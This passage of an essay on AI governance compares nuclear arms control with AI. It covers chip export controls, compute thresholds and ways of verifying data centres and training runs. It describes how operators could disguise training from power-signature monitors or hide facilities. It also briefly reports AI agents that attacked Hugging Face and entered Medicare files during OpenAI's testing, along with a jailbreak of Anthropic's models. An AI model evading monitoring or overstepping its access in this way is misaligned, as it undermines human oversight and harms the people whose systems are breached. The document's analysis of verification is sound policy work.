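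Chips are a more promising thing to control because they can't be copied the way a file can. Critics of the nuclear analogy disagree about how promising they are. Klyman and Piliero call the need for scarce physical inputs the one fortunate similarity between the bomb and AI, and note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. AI Frontiers denies that AI has any equivalent of enriched uranium. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

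The AI Frontiers article accepts that chip production is very concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But the article points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up because they have a strong commercial incentive.

Smuggling is the weaker of these two objections. Nuclear controls leaked as well, most famously when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A chip regime can also tolerate leaks that would be disastrous with uranium. One theft of 28 kilograms of uranium may be enough for a bomb, but a hundred smuggled chips are far too few to train a frontier model. Chips can be reused, however, so a company that collects smuggled chips for several years can train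 one model after another on them.

The objection about catching up is stronger. Pakistan developed its own uranium enrichment when it could not buy what it needed, but hardly anyone would pay for the product on the open market. A Chinese company that learns to make excellent AI chips will have customers worldwide, and the embargo guarantees its first customers. Export controls on a commercial technology therefore help fund substitutes for it, which controls on bomb material rarely do.

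### Where civilian use ends

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and the IAEA counts anything at 20 percent or above as highly enriched. An inspector can measure a sample's enrichment. A country whose only reactors run on 4 percent fuel has no innocent explanation for having uranium enriched to 90 percent.

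The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, so the levels are less reassuring than they look. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope, uranium-238, for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment there are 24, and at 20 percent there are four. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. The standard formula gives the shares of this work below, for a plant whose waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

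| Enrichment level | Typical use | Share of the work towards 90 percent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | None |
| 4 percent | Power stations | About 74 percent |
| 20 percent | Some research reactors | About 92 percent |
| 60 percent | Hardly any civilian use; Iran reached this level | About 98 percent |
| 90 percent | Weapons | All |

Klyman and Piliero nevertheless see a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear technology, writing that neither reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) nor enriching uranium to bomb grade has a peaceful purpose. This claim is too strong, because France reprocesses used fuel from its power stations, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1974 India set off its first nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful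 purposes.

The nuclear line is partly a convention, but inspectors can measure where a country stands in relation to it. AI has no comparable measure. In Klyman and Piliero's example, the same model that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Developers do test whether their models give real help with such tasks, and the scores are the closest equivalent to an enrichment level. But they are less reliable than measurements of a uranium sample, which are the same at every competent laboratory, because a model that fails a test may pass it later if someone finds a better prompt.

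Daalder reports that Dario Amodei has compared the most powerful AI models to nuclear material that could be turned into a weapon. This is better than the comparison to the bomb, because nuclear material has civilian uses and governments license companies to handle it. But it still suggests that civilian and military uses are easier to separate than they are with AI.

Dual use alone would be a manageable problem, but AI is also said to be a general-purpose technology, so countries would sacrifice more by forgoing it. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country can give up enrichment and buy its fuel abroad with little harm to its economy, and the United Arab Emirates has formally promised to do so. A country that gave up advanced chips would lose something in medicine, banking, farming and defence, so its government would expect far more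 in return.

Dual use is a strong objection to keeping AI from whole countries but a weaker one to licensing particular sales, because governments already license ordinary commercial goods. For example, manufacturers use the liquid thiodiglycol in ballpoint pen ink, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Nobody can tell from the liquid what a buyer intends to do with it, so members of the Australia Group ask who the buyer is, how much they want and what they say it is for. A government could require a cloud company to ask the same questions of a customer who wants to rent ten thousand chips.

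The AI Frontiers article also plays down the danger that AI will help countries build weapons of mass destruction. It says AI is only one of several things that could help, along with more physics PhDs, and that governments do not regulate degrees the way they regulate weapons. But governments do restrict some advanced study. In 2006 the UN Security Council asked all countries to prevent specialised training of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's nuclear programme, and Britain has vetted many foreign students in sensitive subjects since 2007.

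The article makes a better point about strategic value. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, so a nonproliferation treaty has a clear event to prevent. AI becomes useful by degrees, and no particular model marks the point at which a country has acquired it. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception. For anything short of that, treaty writers would have to choose a threshold themselves.

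### The case for chip controls

Defenders of chip controls argue that even if nobody can control a finished model or sort good uses from bad, a frontier developer still needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, in data centres too large to hide easily. The argument also partly applies to stolen models, because a thief still needs chips to run one, and with a few servers can run far fewer copies than its developer can.

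Klyman and Piliero partly accept this. They think governments can control who builds the most advanced models, but many models only one generation behind are free to download. AI Frontiers similarly concedes that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and says the main question is how to use that time. The practical disagreement is therefore about how long the delay lasts and whether it justifies the drawbacks of the controls.

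Klyman and Piliero would rely mainly on rules about behaviour. In 2015, for example, Obama and Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning to hack. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit but lets them build rockets. Such rules suit governments, which have reputations to protect and can expect retaliation, but will not restrain a terrorist group.

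Terrorism is the strongest reason for nonproliferation, but it is also the threat that nonproliferation is least able to prevent. A small group will probably use a model that someone else has trained, which takes few chips. Chip controls could therefore help only indirectly, by limiting how many developers can make a dangerous model, and only if those developers kept it to themselves. If this delayed the model's spread, governments could use the time to repair vulnerable software or prepare vaccines, which would still protect people afterward.

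### A fixed threshold after three years

Since AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level, proposals often set a threshold based on how much computing power a developer uses in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could require a licence for training above the same threshold.

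Suppose that a developer today needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same capability will need 10^25 divided by g^t FLOP after t years. After three years, the requirement will have fallen by a factor of 27 if efficiency improves threefold each year, or 216 if it improves sixfold.

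The table converts these amounts into numbers of chips. It assumes a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 (2022) achieves in practice.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | About 2,900 |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | About 500 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | About 110 |
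| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 | About 13 |

A purchase of 2,900 advanced chips would attract attention. Thirteen chips would fit in two ordinary servers, and newer chips would reduce the number further. In three years, the fixed threshold would still cover the largest commercial models but would no longer cover the virus model.

A safety margin helps for a while. If negotiators set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what the capability needs today, the margin would last about 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year and 1.3 years if it improved sixfold. SALT I took longer than that to negotiate. Negotiators could also agree to lower the threshold regularly, and the European Commission can already change its own without a new law. But a threshold of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP would catch a great many harmless projects, and most of their developers would not know how to make a virus.

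The rates are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the sixfold row is slightly beyond the fast end. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and skill at a dangerous task may not improve at the same rate.

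The true rate for small developers could be much slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most past gains came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far less than earlier estimates implied. If so, a group with 13 chips may have to wait much longer than three years. But the wait could be shorter, because a small developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the work, and because both studies used data from before AI systems did much AI research themselves.

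Even the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure depends partly on the bomb designer's skill. American critics have argued since the 1990s that a good designer could make a bomb with a fraction of that amount, but the agency has kept the figure. There is still a physical minimum, because too little uranium will not sustain a chain reaction however skilled the designer is. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computing power that a dangerous AI capability requires.

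The purpose of a threshold also determines whether it should rise or fall over time. Regulators who want to watch the leading developers should raise it as training runs grow, to avoid wasting time on ordinary models. They would have to lower it every year to keep one dangerous capability from spreading. A treaty meant to do both would need two thresholds, and after a few years the lower one would apply to far more developers than any inspection agency could visit.

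## Verification: what an inspector could count

A treaty threshold is useful only if each side can tell whether the other has crossed it. Nuclear negotiators took decades to develop thresholds that both sides could check, and New START reflects what they had learned by 2010.

### How New START worked

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missiles and bombers in total, including those not in service, according to NTI's *New START Fact Sheet* (2021).

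Each government first declared its weapons to the other. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these declarations included the number of warheads on each deployed missile, which no earlier treaty had required. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, and each side notified the other of changes.

Inspectors then checked the declarations on up to 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. They could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided the inspectors could still count them.

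Ten visits a year would give inspectors a good chance of catching large-scale cheating among hundreds of missiles, because a country could not know which missiles they would choose. Suppose it had secretly added warheads to a tenth of its missiles. The chance that ten random checks would all miss them is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so inspectors would have about a 65 percent chance of catching the country within a year and an 88 percent chance within two. If it had added warheads to only 2 percent of its missiles, it would probably escape detection for three years but gain very few warheads.

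Each side used satellites to look for undeclared weapons and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The system still depended on continued cooperation. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

SALT I and the ABM Treaty had no inspections, so they limited things satellites could see, such as missile silos and large radars. The INF Treaty introduced inspections fifteen years later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how about 30 monitors lived beside a missile factory and checked any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that inspectors used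 a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads.

A satellite image could show a building without showing what it was for. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Soviet government said was for tracking objects in space. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Because of that rule, a radar's location gave some evidence of its purpose. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

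Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although earlier, weaker ones have. This record is good, but the systems have faced few hard tests. American intelligence discovered the best-known violation of the INF Treaty, a Russian cruise missile, years after the treaty's inspections ended in 2001.

### Missiles are objects and AI is software

Kissinger and Allison doubted that inspectors could count AI models as they count missiles, and wrote that the main advances in AI happen in laboratories and in people's minds. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre add in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. If a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its software, a government can also change the software after the inspectors leave, which takes much less time than building another missile.

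Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers also have no accepted method for showing in advance that an AI system will do harm. So an inspector with full access to a model might still not know whether it broke the rules.

Baker notes that nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because getting them is the hardest step in building a bomb, while designing the weapon is comparatively simple. Physicists worked out the bomb in their heads, but inspectors never had to monitor their ideas. The objection that AI can't be inspected because it is developed in people's minds therefore succeeds only if AI has no physical step that is equally hard to avoid.

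Inspectors could count the specialised chips used to train frontier AI models, since developers run thousands of them for weeks or months. For this reason, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check. But better methods keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires, and a finished model needs far less hardware to run than to train. Lamberth and Scharre therefore think controls on computing work best at the training stage.

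Governments could regulate military AI without examining its software. Those worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. The INF Treaty did something similar when it banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones of the same range, because nobody could easily tell them apart. The disadvantage is that armies have to give up weapons that nobody was worried about. Governments could also agree on rules for how unmanned ships behave near other vessels, since other navies can observe that behaviour. But neither method would reveal what part software plays inside a nuclear command centre.

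### Finding data centres and chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its declared models and their outputs as it claims, that those models and their data and code have the properties the rules require, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Iraq shows why the last check matters. Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb by using secret ones.

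Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt estimate rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were trying to hide it.

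Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. The table below shows how long a facility would take to reach three possible limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier threshold example.

| H100-class chips | View from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
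| 1,000 | An ordinary commercial building | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually recognisable | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Satellites are useful for verifying a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, because any site able to finish one within a year would be enormous. They are of little use for verifying the 10^24 FLOP limit that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes, because a thousand chips in an unremarkable building could reach it in a month.

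Chip records could help inspectors find what satellites miss. Because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

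The million missing chips are probably spread among many small owners rather than gathered in one secret data centre. But a tenth of them in one place would be enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run within a year. With that many chips missing, an AI inventory would also start out much less complete than New START's, in which each side listed every missile by number.

### Checking what the chips do

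Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what it is doing, and its electricity use can help them tell. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Chips that answer customers' requests don't follow this pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an outside meter could pick up this rhythm. In their simulations it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent operator would face nearly three false alarms a day. They therefore combined the readings over a day, which reduced the false alarm rate to roughly one in a thousand.

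They also simulated operators who tried to disguise their training. The most successful disguise escaped detection for a day in 13 percent of runs. In a small real experiment, it nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. That would be a heavy burden for a company in a race, though a government might accept it.

Their study used simulated data centres, and some legitimate work has a rhythm much like that of training. In the main tests, one large job used 90 percent of the computing power, so the results are weak evidence about a prohibited run that takes up a small part of a busy site. Work on real hardware has begun with single chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some taken while training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

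An inspector could learn more from the operator's own records. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a secure computer repeats part of a declared training run to check that it gets the same result, and sensors are used to estimate whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Devices on the cables between chips could provide another check. Baker and colleagues think determined governments could probably get around these technical methods until researchers have improved and tested them.

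Governments could use whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner because these need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. An inspector living at a data centre is a crude substitute for a secure chip, but the INF Treaty's factory monitors did a similar job.

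Inspectors could also test the finished model, although a model that does not help with a cyberattack in one test might do so in another. Testing requires staff and computing power. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US government testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes Bessent's plan for Washington and Beijing to share test methods. This would help, but using the same test would not by itself let either government check the other's results.

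### What 946 megawatts reveals

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, that would power about 950,000 H100s, and newer chips would do more work with the same power. A site of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 in about a month.

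Someone with satellite images, building permits and company documents could learn roughly that much without going inside. They could watch the site expand and estimate an upper limit on what it could train in a given time. They could not tell whether it was training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions, because both uses need the same power lines and cooling. The Krasnoyarsk radar's location was evidence of a violation because the treaty allowed no such radar there, but a data centre's location does not show what is running inside it.

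Suppose a treaty bans undeclared training above 10^27 FLOP, and the operator of a site capable of such training declares that it only runs models for customers. Inspectors could first count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. This would confirm the site's capacity but not how it was being used. A power meter outside the site might then show whether most of it was being used for training. If the power draw followed a pattern typical of training, the operator would have to explain why, perhaps by showing that a harmless job had produced it.

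To determine whether the site had carried out a prohibited run, inspectors would need records of what its chips had done and some way to check them. The site can perform about 9.8 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take up the whole site for about a month, or half of it for two months, and would be hard to hide in the records. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would be far harder to enforce. A prohibited run could then make up only about 1 percent of the site's operations in a month, and inspectors would need to account for those operations with a margin of error below 1 percent to detect it.

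Nuclear inspectors also have difficulty accounting for all the material at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as potentially enough for a bomb. To rule out the loss of eight kilograms in a year by bookkeeping alone, the agency would need measurements accurate to within a tenth of a percent, so it also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors at the plant.

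If the treaty instead banned any model that can design a dangerous virus, even perfect records of a site's computing would not show whether it had complied. Inspectors would have to test the model and confirm that it was the one the site had trained. If the tests found no such ability, inspectors would have good evidence of compliance but not proof.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. The IAEA usually schedules its visits one, three or twelve months apart, depending on how soon a country could turn the material into a weapon. A site the size of Colossus 2 could complete a 10^27-operation training run between monthly visits, and its owner could copy the model the same day. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, makes this point in War on the Rocks. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he argues that a system that catches a violation only after someone has copied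 the model provides "information, not a warning". He recommends monitoring during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

### The price of being inspected

Inspection methods that reveal more about compliance also tend to reveal more about everything else. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off partly explains why arms control is rare. A country needs to see enough to trust its rival, but what it sees may also help it in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building. A large computing cluster, for example, might serve customers, scientists and an intelligence agency in the same week.

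New START solved a small version of the secrecy problem with covers that let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Daley wants AI monitoring to show inspectors what they need to verify while hiding the rest, and to let the inspected country check what they have collected. He calls this "filterability", and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined government. Months of readings from even a power meter could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. The inspecting country could also keep the data and analyse it again with better AI.

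*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests one way to limit what inspectors learn. Special-purpose devices in each country's data centres would send evidence to a separate data centre that both countries trusted, which would check it without revealing the underlying secrets. This separate data centre would be difficult to build because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips.

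Baker is fairly optimistic, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed even the locations of their nuclear bases. This is a good precedent for disclosing where data centres are, but a weaker one for letting a rival see how a laboratory trains its models, since satellites had already shown each side most of the other's bases. Kissinger's 2019 remark about the value of a rival's ignorance applies most strongly to training methods.

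Daley also thinks the difficulties can make each other worse. A government that fears spying allows less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which look even more like spying. The 1963 quarrel over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year was partly of this kind. Scientists could estimate the chance of missing an underground explosion, but politicians had to decide what chance was acceptable. Opponents of a test ban also argued that the Soviet Union could muffle explosions in huge underground cavities, which was physically possible, though nobody knew how practical it was.

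More sensitive monitoring equipment might not end disputes over inspections, because it also collects more secret information. But these disputes need not prevent every agreement. When negotiators couldn't agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, they left those tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

### Which agreements governments could check

The table sorts possible AI agreements by how well another government could check them in late 2026.

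| Agreement | What inspectors would look at | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on, or notice of, very large data centres | Buildings, cooling and power lines | Checkable now, mostly by satellite |
| A register of newly made advanced chips | Factory output and sales records | Checkable now if the main producing countries cooperate |
| Declaration of training runs near 10^27 FLOP | Power readings, records and repeated calculations | Needs new tools, though resident inspectors could do part of the work |
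| Safety tests before release | Test results, and proof that the released model is the one tested | Needs new tools and agreed tests |
| Limits on small training runs | A few chips in ordinary buildings | Looks uncheckable |
| Human control over military decisions | Software and procedures inside command centres | Looks uncheckable from outside |

The chip register would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to take part, as well as the United States and China. China would also have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, and it has an obvious reason to refuse while the United States uses the same supply chain to restrict its access to chips.

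Researchers in the two countries have begun to work together on the middle rows. On 24 November, American, Chinese and other scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares verification based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions belongs in the last row. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. The two governments may still keep to the understanding, since neither wants software to start a war, but each will have to rely on its own spies and on the other's interest in complying.

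Preparing to verify an AI treaty could take a long time. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Waiting for a treaty would make AI verification harder, because inspectors can track a chip from the factory much more easily than they can find it several years later, after it has changed owners several times. The United States, Taiwan and the other producers could start keeping shared records of new chips now, without asking China to accept inspectors.

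## Private developers in a system built for states

Companies own most of the data centres and models that an AI inspector would want to examine, whereas missile inspectors dealt with governments that owned everything they had come to count. After Gorbachev agreed to give up the Soviet Union's intermediate-range missiles, he could order his officers to destroy them because his government owned them. An American president who agreed to limit AI would be making a promise on behalf of Google, OpenAI and other companies that had not signed the agreement.

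Private companies did help build the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. But the government owned the reactors and decided what they produced, and in 1946 Congress made all such material public property. The objection is therefore about who owns and directs AI work, and it would matter little if AI researchers merely worked for government contractors.

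The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), published in March, summarises a discussion held in Washington that February among more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They noted that the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, presumably in today's money, while investment in AI data centres has passed $400 billion, most of it private. They thought this left the US government with little direct influence over the course of AI research. Several participants also disliked references to the Manhattan Project, because the government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through central secrecy.

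Commentators often conflate three worries about private developers: that governments cannot make the companies obey, that governments do not know what the companies have built, and that commercial interests will distort what governments want. Kissinger and Allison raised the third in 2023. A new law might make companies obey, but it would do little about a government that had come to see its companies' interests as its own.

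### Private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments already use a treaty to bind private companies in the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make or keep chemical weapons and requires each member to pass criminal laws that extend the ban to everyone on its territory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by how useful they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. Thiodiglycol, which is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas, is on the second list. A company that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of it in a year must tell its own government, which passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. If the company handles more than ten tonnes, the organisation can send inspectors for up to four days, with 48 hours'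 notice. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration, and look for signs that the plant has made a more dangerous chemical. Before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year.

IAEA safeguards similarly reach private operators through states. The agency makes its agreement with a state, which must keep national accounts of its nuclear material. The state therefore requires operators to measure and record what they hold, and to let inspectors in. For example, IAEA inspectors work at the Rokkasho plant, which belongs to Japan Nuclear Fuel, a company owned mainly by electric utilities.

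Governments committed the worst known breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention, not private industry. International investigators found that Syria's government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after it joined the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty between states can bind private companies, but AI companies would be harder to win over. No large chemical company wanted to sell sarin, so the ban cost the industry almost nothing. American manufacturers lobbied for the treaty, partly because its members would stop trading some of the listed chemicals with countries outside it. An AI treaty that limited the most capable models would restrict the product the companies hope to sell, so they would have far more reason to resist it and to look for gaps once it was in force.

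### The export controls of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast it can act against an AI company. Anthropic was offering the public Fable 5, a version of its strongest model with extra safeguards, and also had a less restricted version, Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an order to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told developers to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users' nationality.

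Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed, but warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

The ban lasted 18 days. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for these and future models and to report any malicious activity involving them. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

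This is strong evidence against the claim that states cannot bind the companies, at least for the United States and American companies. By Anthropic's account, the government recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Participants in the February workshop seem to have underestimated this kind of power, though they were discussing the direction of research, which the order did not restrict.

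The episode is weaker evidence that Washington could carry out a treaty. As Anthropic described it, the order limited who could use the two models but not what Anthropic could train, and American staff could still use the models to build better ones. A Chinese negotiator would want limits on what Americans do, but an export control only keeps American technology from foreigners. The order also worked because customers reached the models through Anthropic's computers. If the company had published the weights, it could not have cut off access.

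The legal basis was also improvised. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order on reviewing new models. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reported that nothing in the order's section on review was to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Commerce Department then used its power over exports to impose something close to one, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set by statute. A foreign government would also have reason to prefer a statute, because a department can withdraw a control imposed by letter simply by sending another.

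### What governments know about the models

The government apparently learned about the jailbreak from another company and acted on that company's technical finding. Gold reports that CNN identified the company as Amazon, which has conflicting financial interests because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sells its own models.

Nuclear secrecy also kept many officials uninformed. Harry Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after he became president, but his own officials could then tell him. A president who wants to know what an AI laboratory can do has to ask the company or test its models.

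The US government has begun to arrange such tests. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a broader arrangement. A developer may submit a model, and agencies led by the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government can examine it for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days and the final order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

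A treaty partner would have several doubts about the review. Developers can decline to take part. The classified test measures hacking skill, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses might not qualify for examination. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

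Timing is a more serious weakness. A review before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does before customers get it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare files did so during OpenAI's own tests. A laboratory could also use an unreleased model for months to speed up its research, and a government that waited until the model was ready for sale would learn about this late.

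Evaluators who work inside the companies could see more. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them as part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are the closest AI equivalent of the INF Treaty's resident monitors, but those monitors worked for the other side's government and reported to it. Evaluators whom the company chooses, and who need its permission to speak, would reassure Beijing and Washington much less.

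### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Seven companies had made a similar joint safety pledge to the Biden administration in July 2023, so the government was still relying on promises after three years of rapid progress.

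The new promises are more specific. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for skills related to cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that any faults are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

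Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee meet by that January date.

The auditors' findings go to the board, so under the accord a company could learn more about its own models without the government learning anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could pass different audits, and an official who read both reports might not be able to tell which company was safer.

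The accord may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. A court might then hold a careless developer to them after an accident. Participants in the February workshop also recommended relying on existing corporate and liability law. Such law could make American companies more careful, but it works mainly after someone has been harmed. A lawsuit between Americans also would not assure China that the United States was keeping a treaty.

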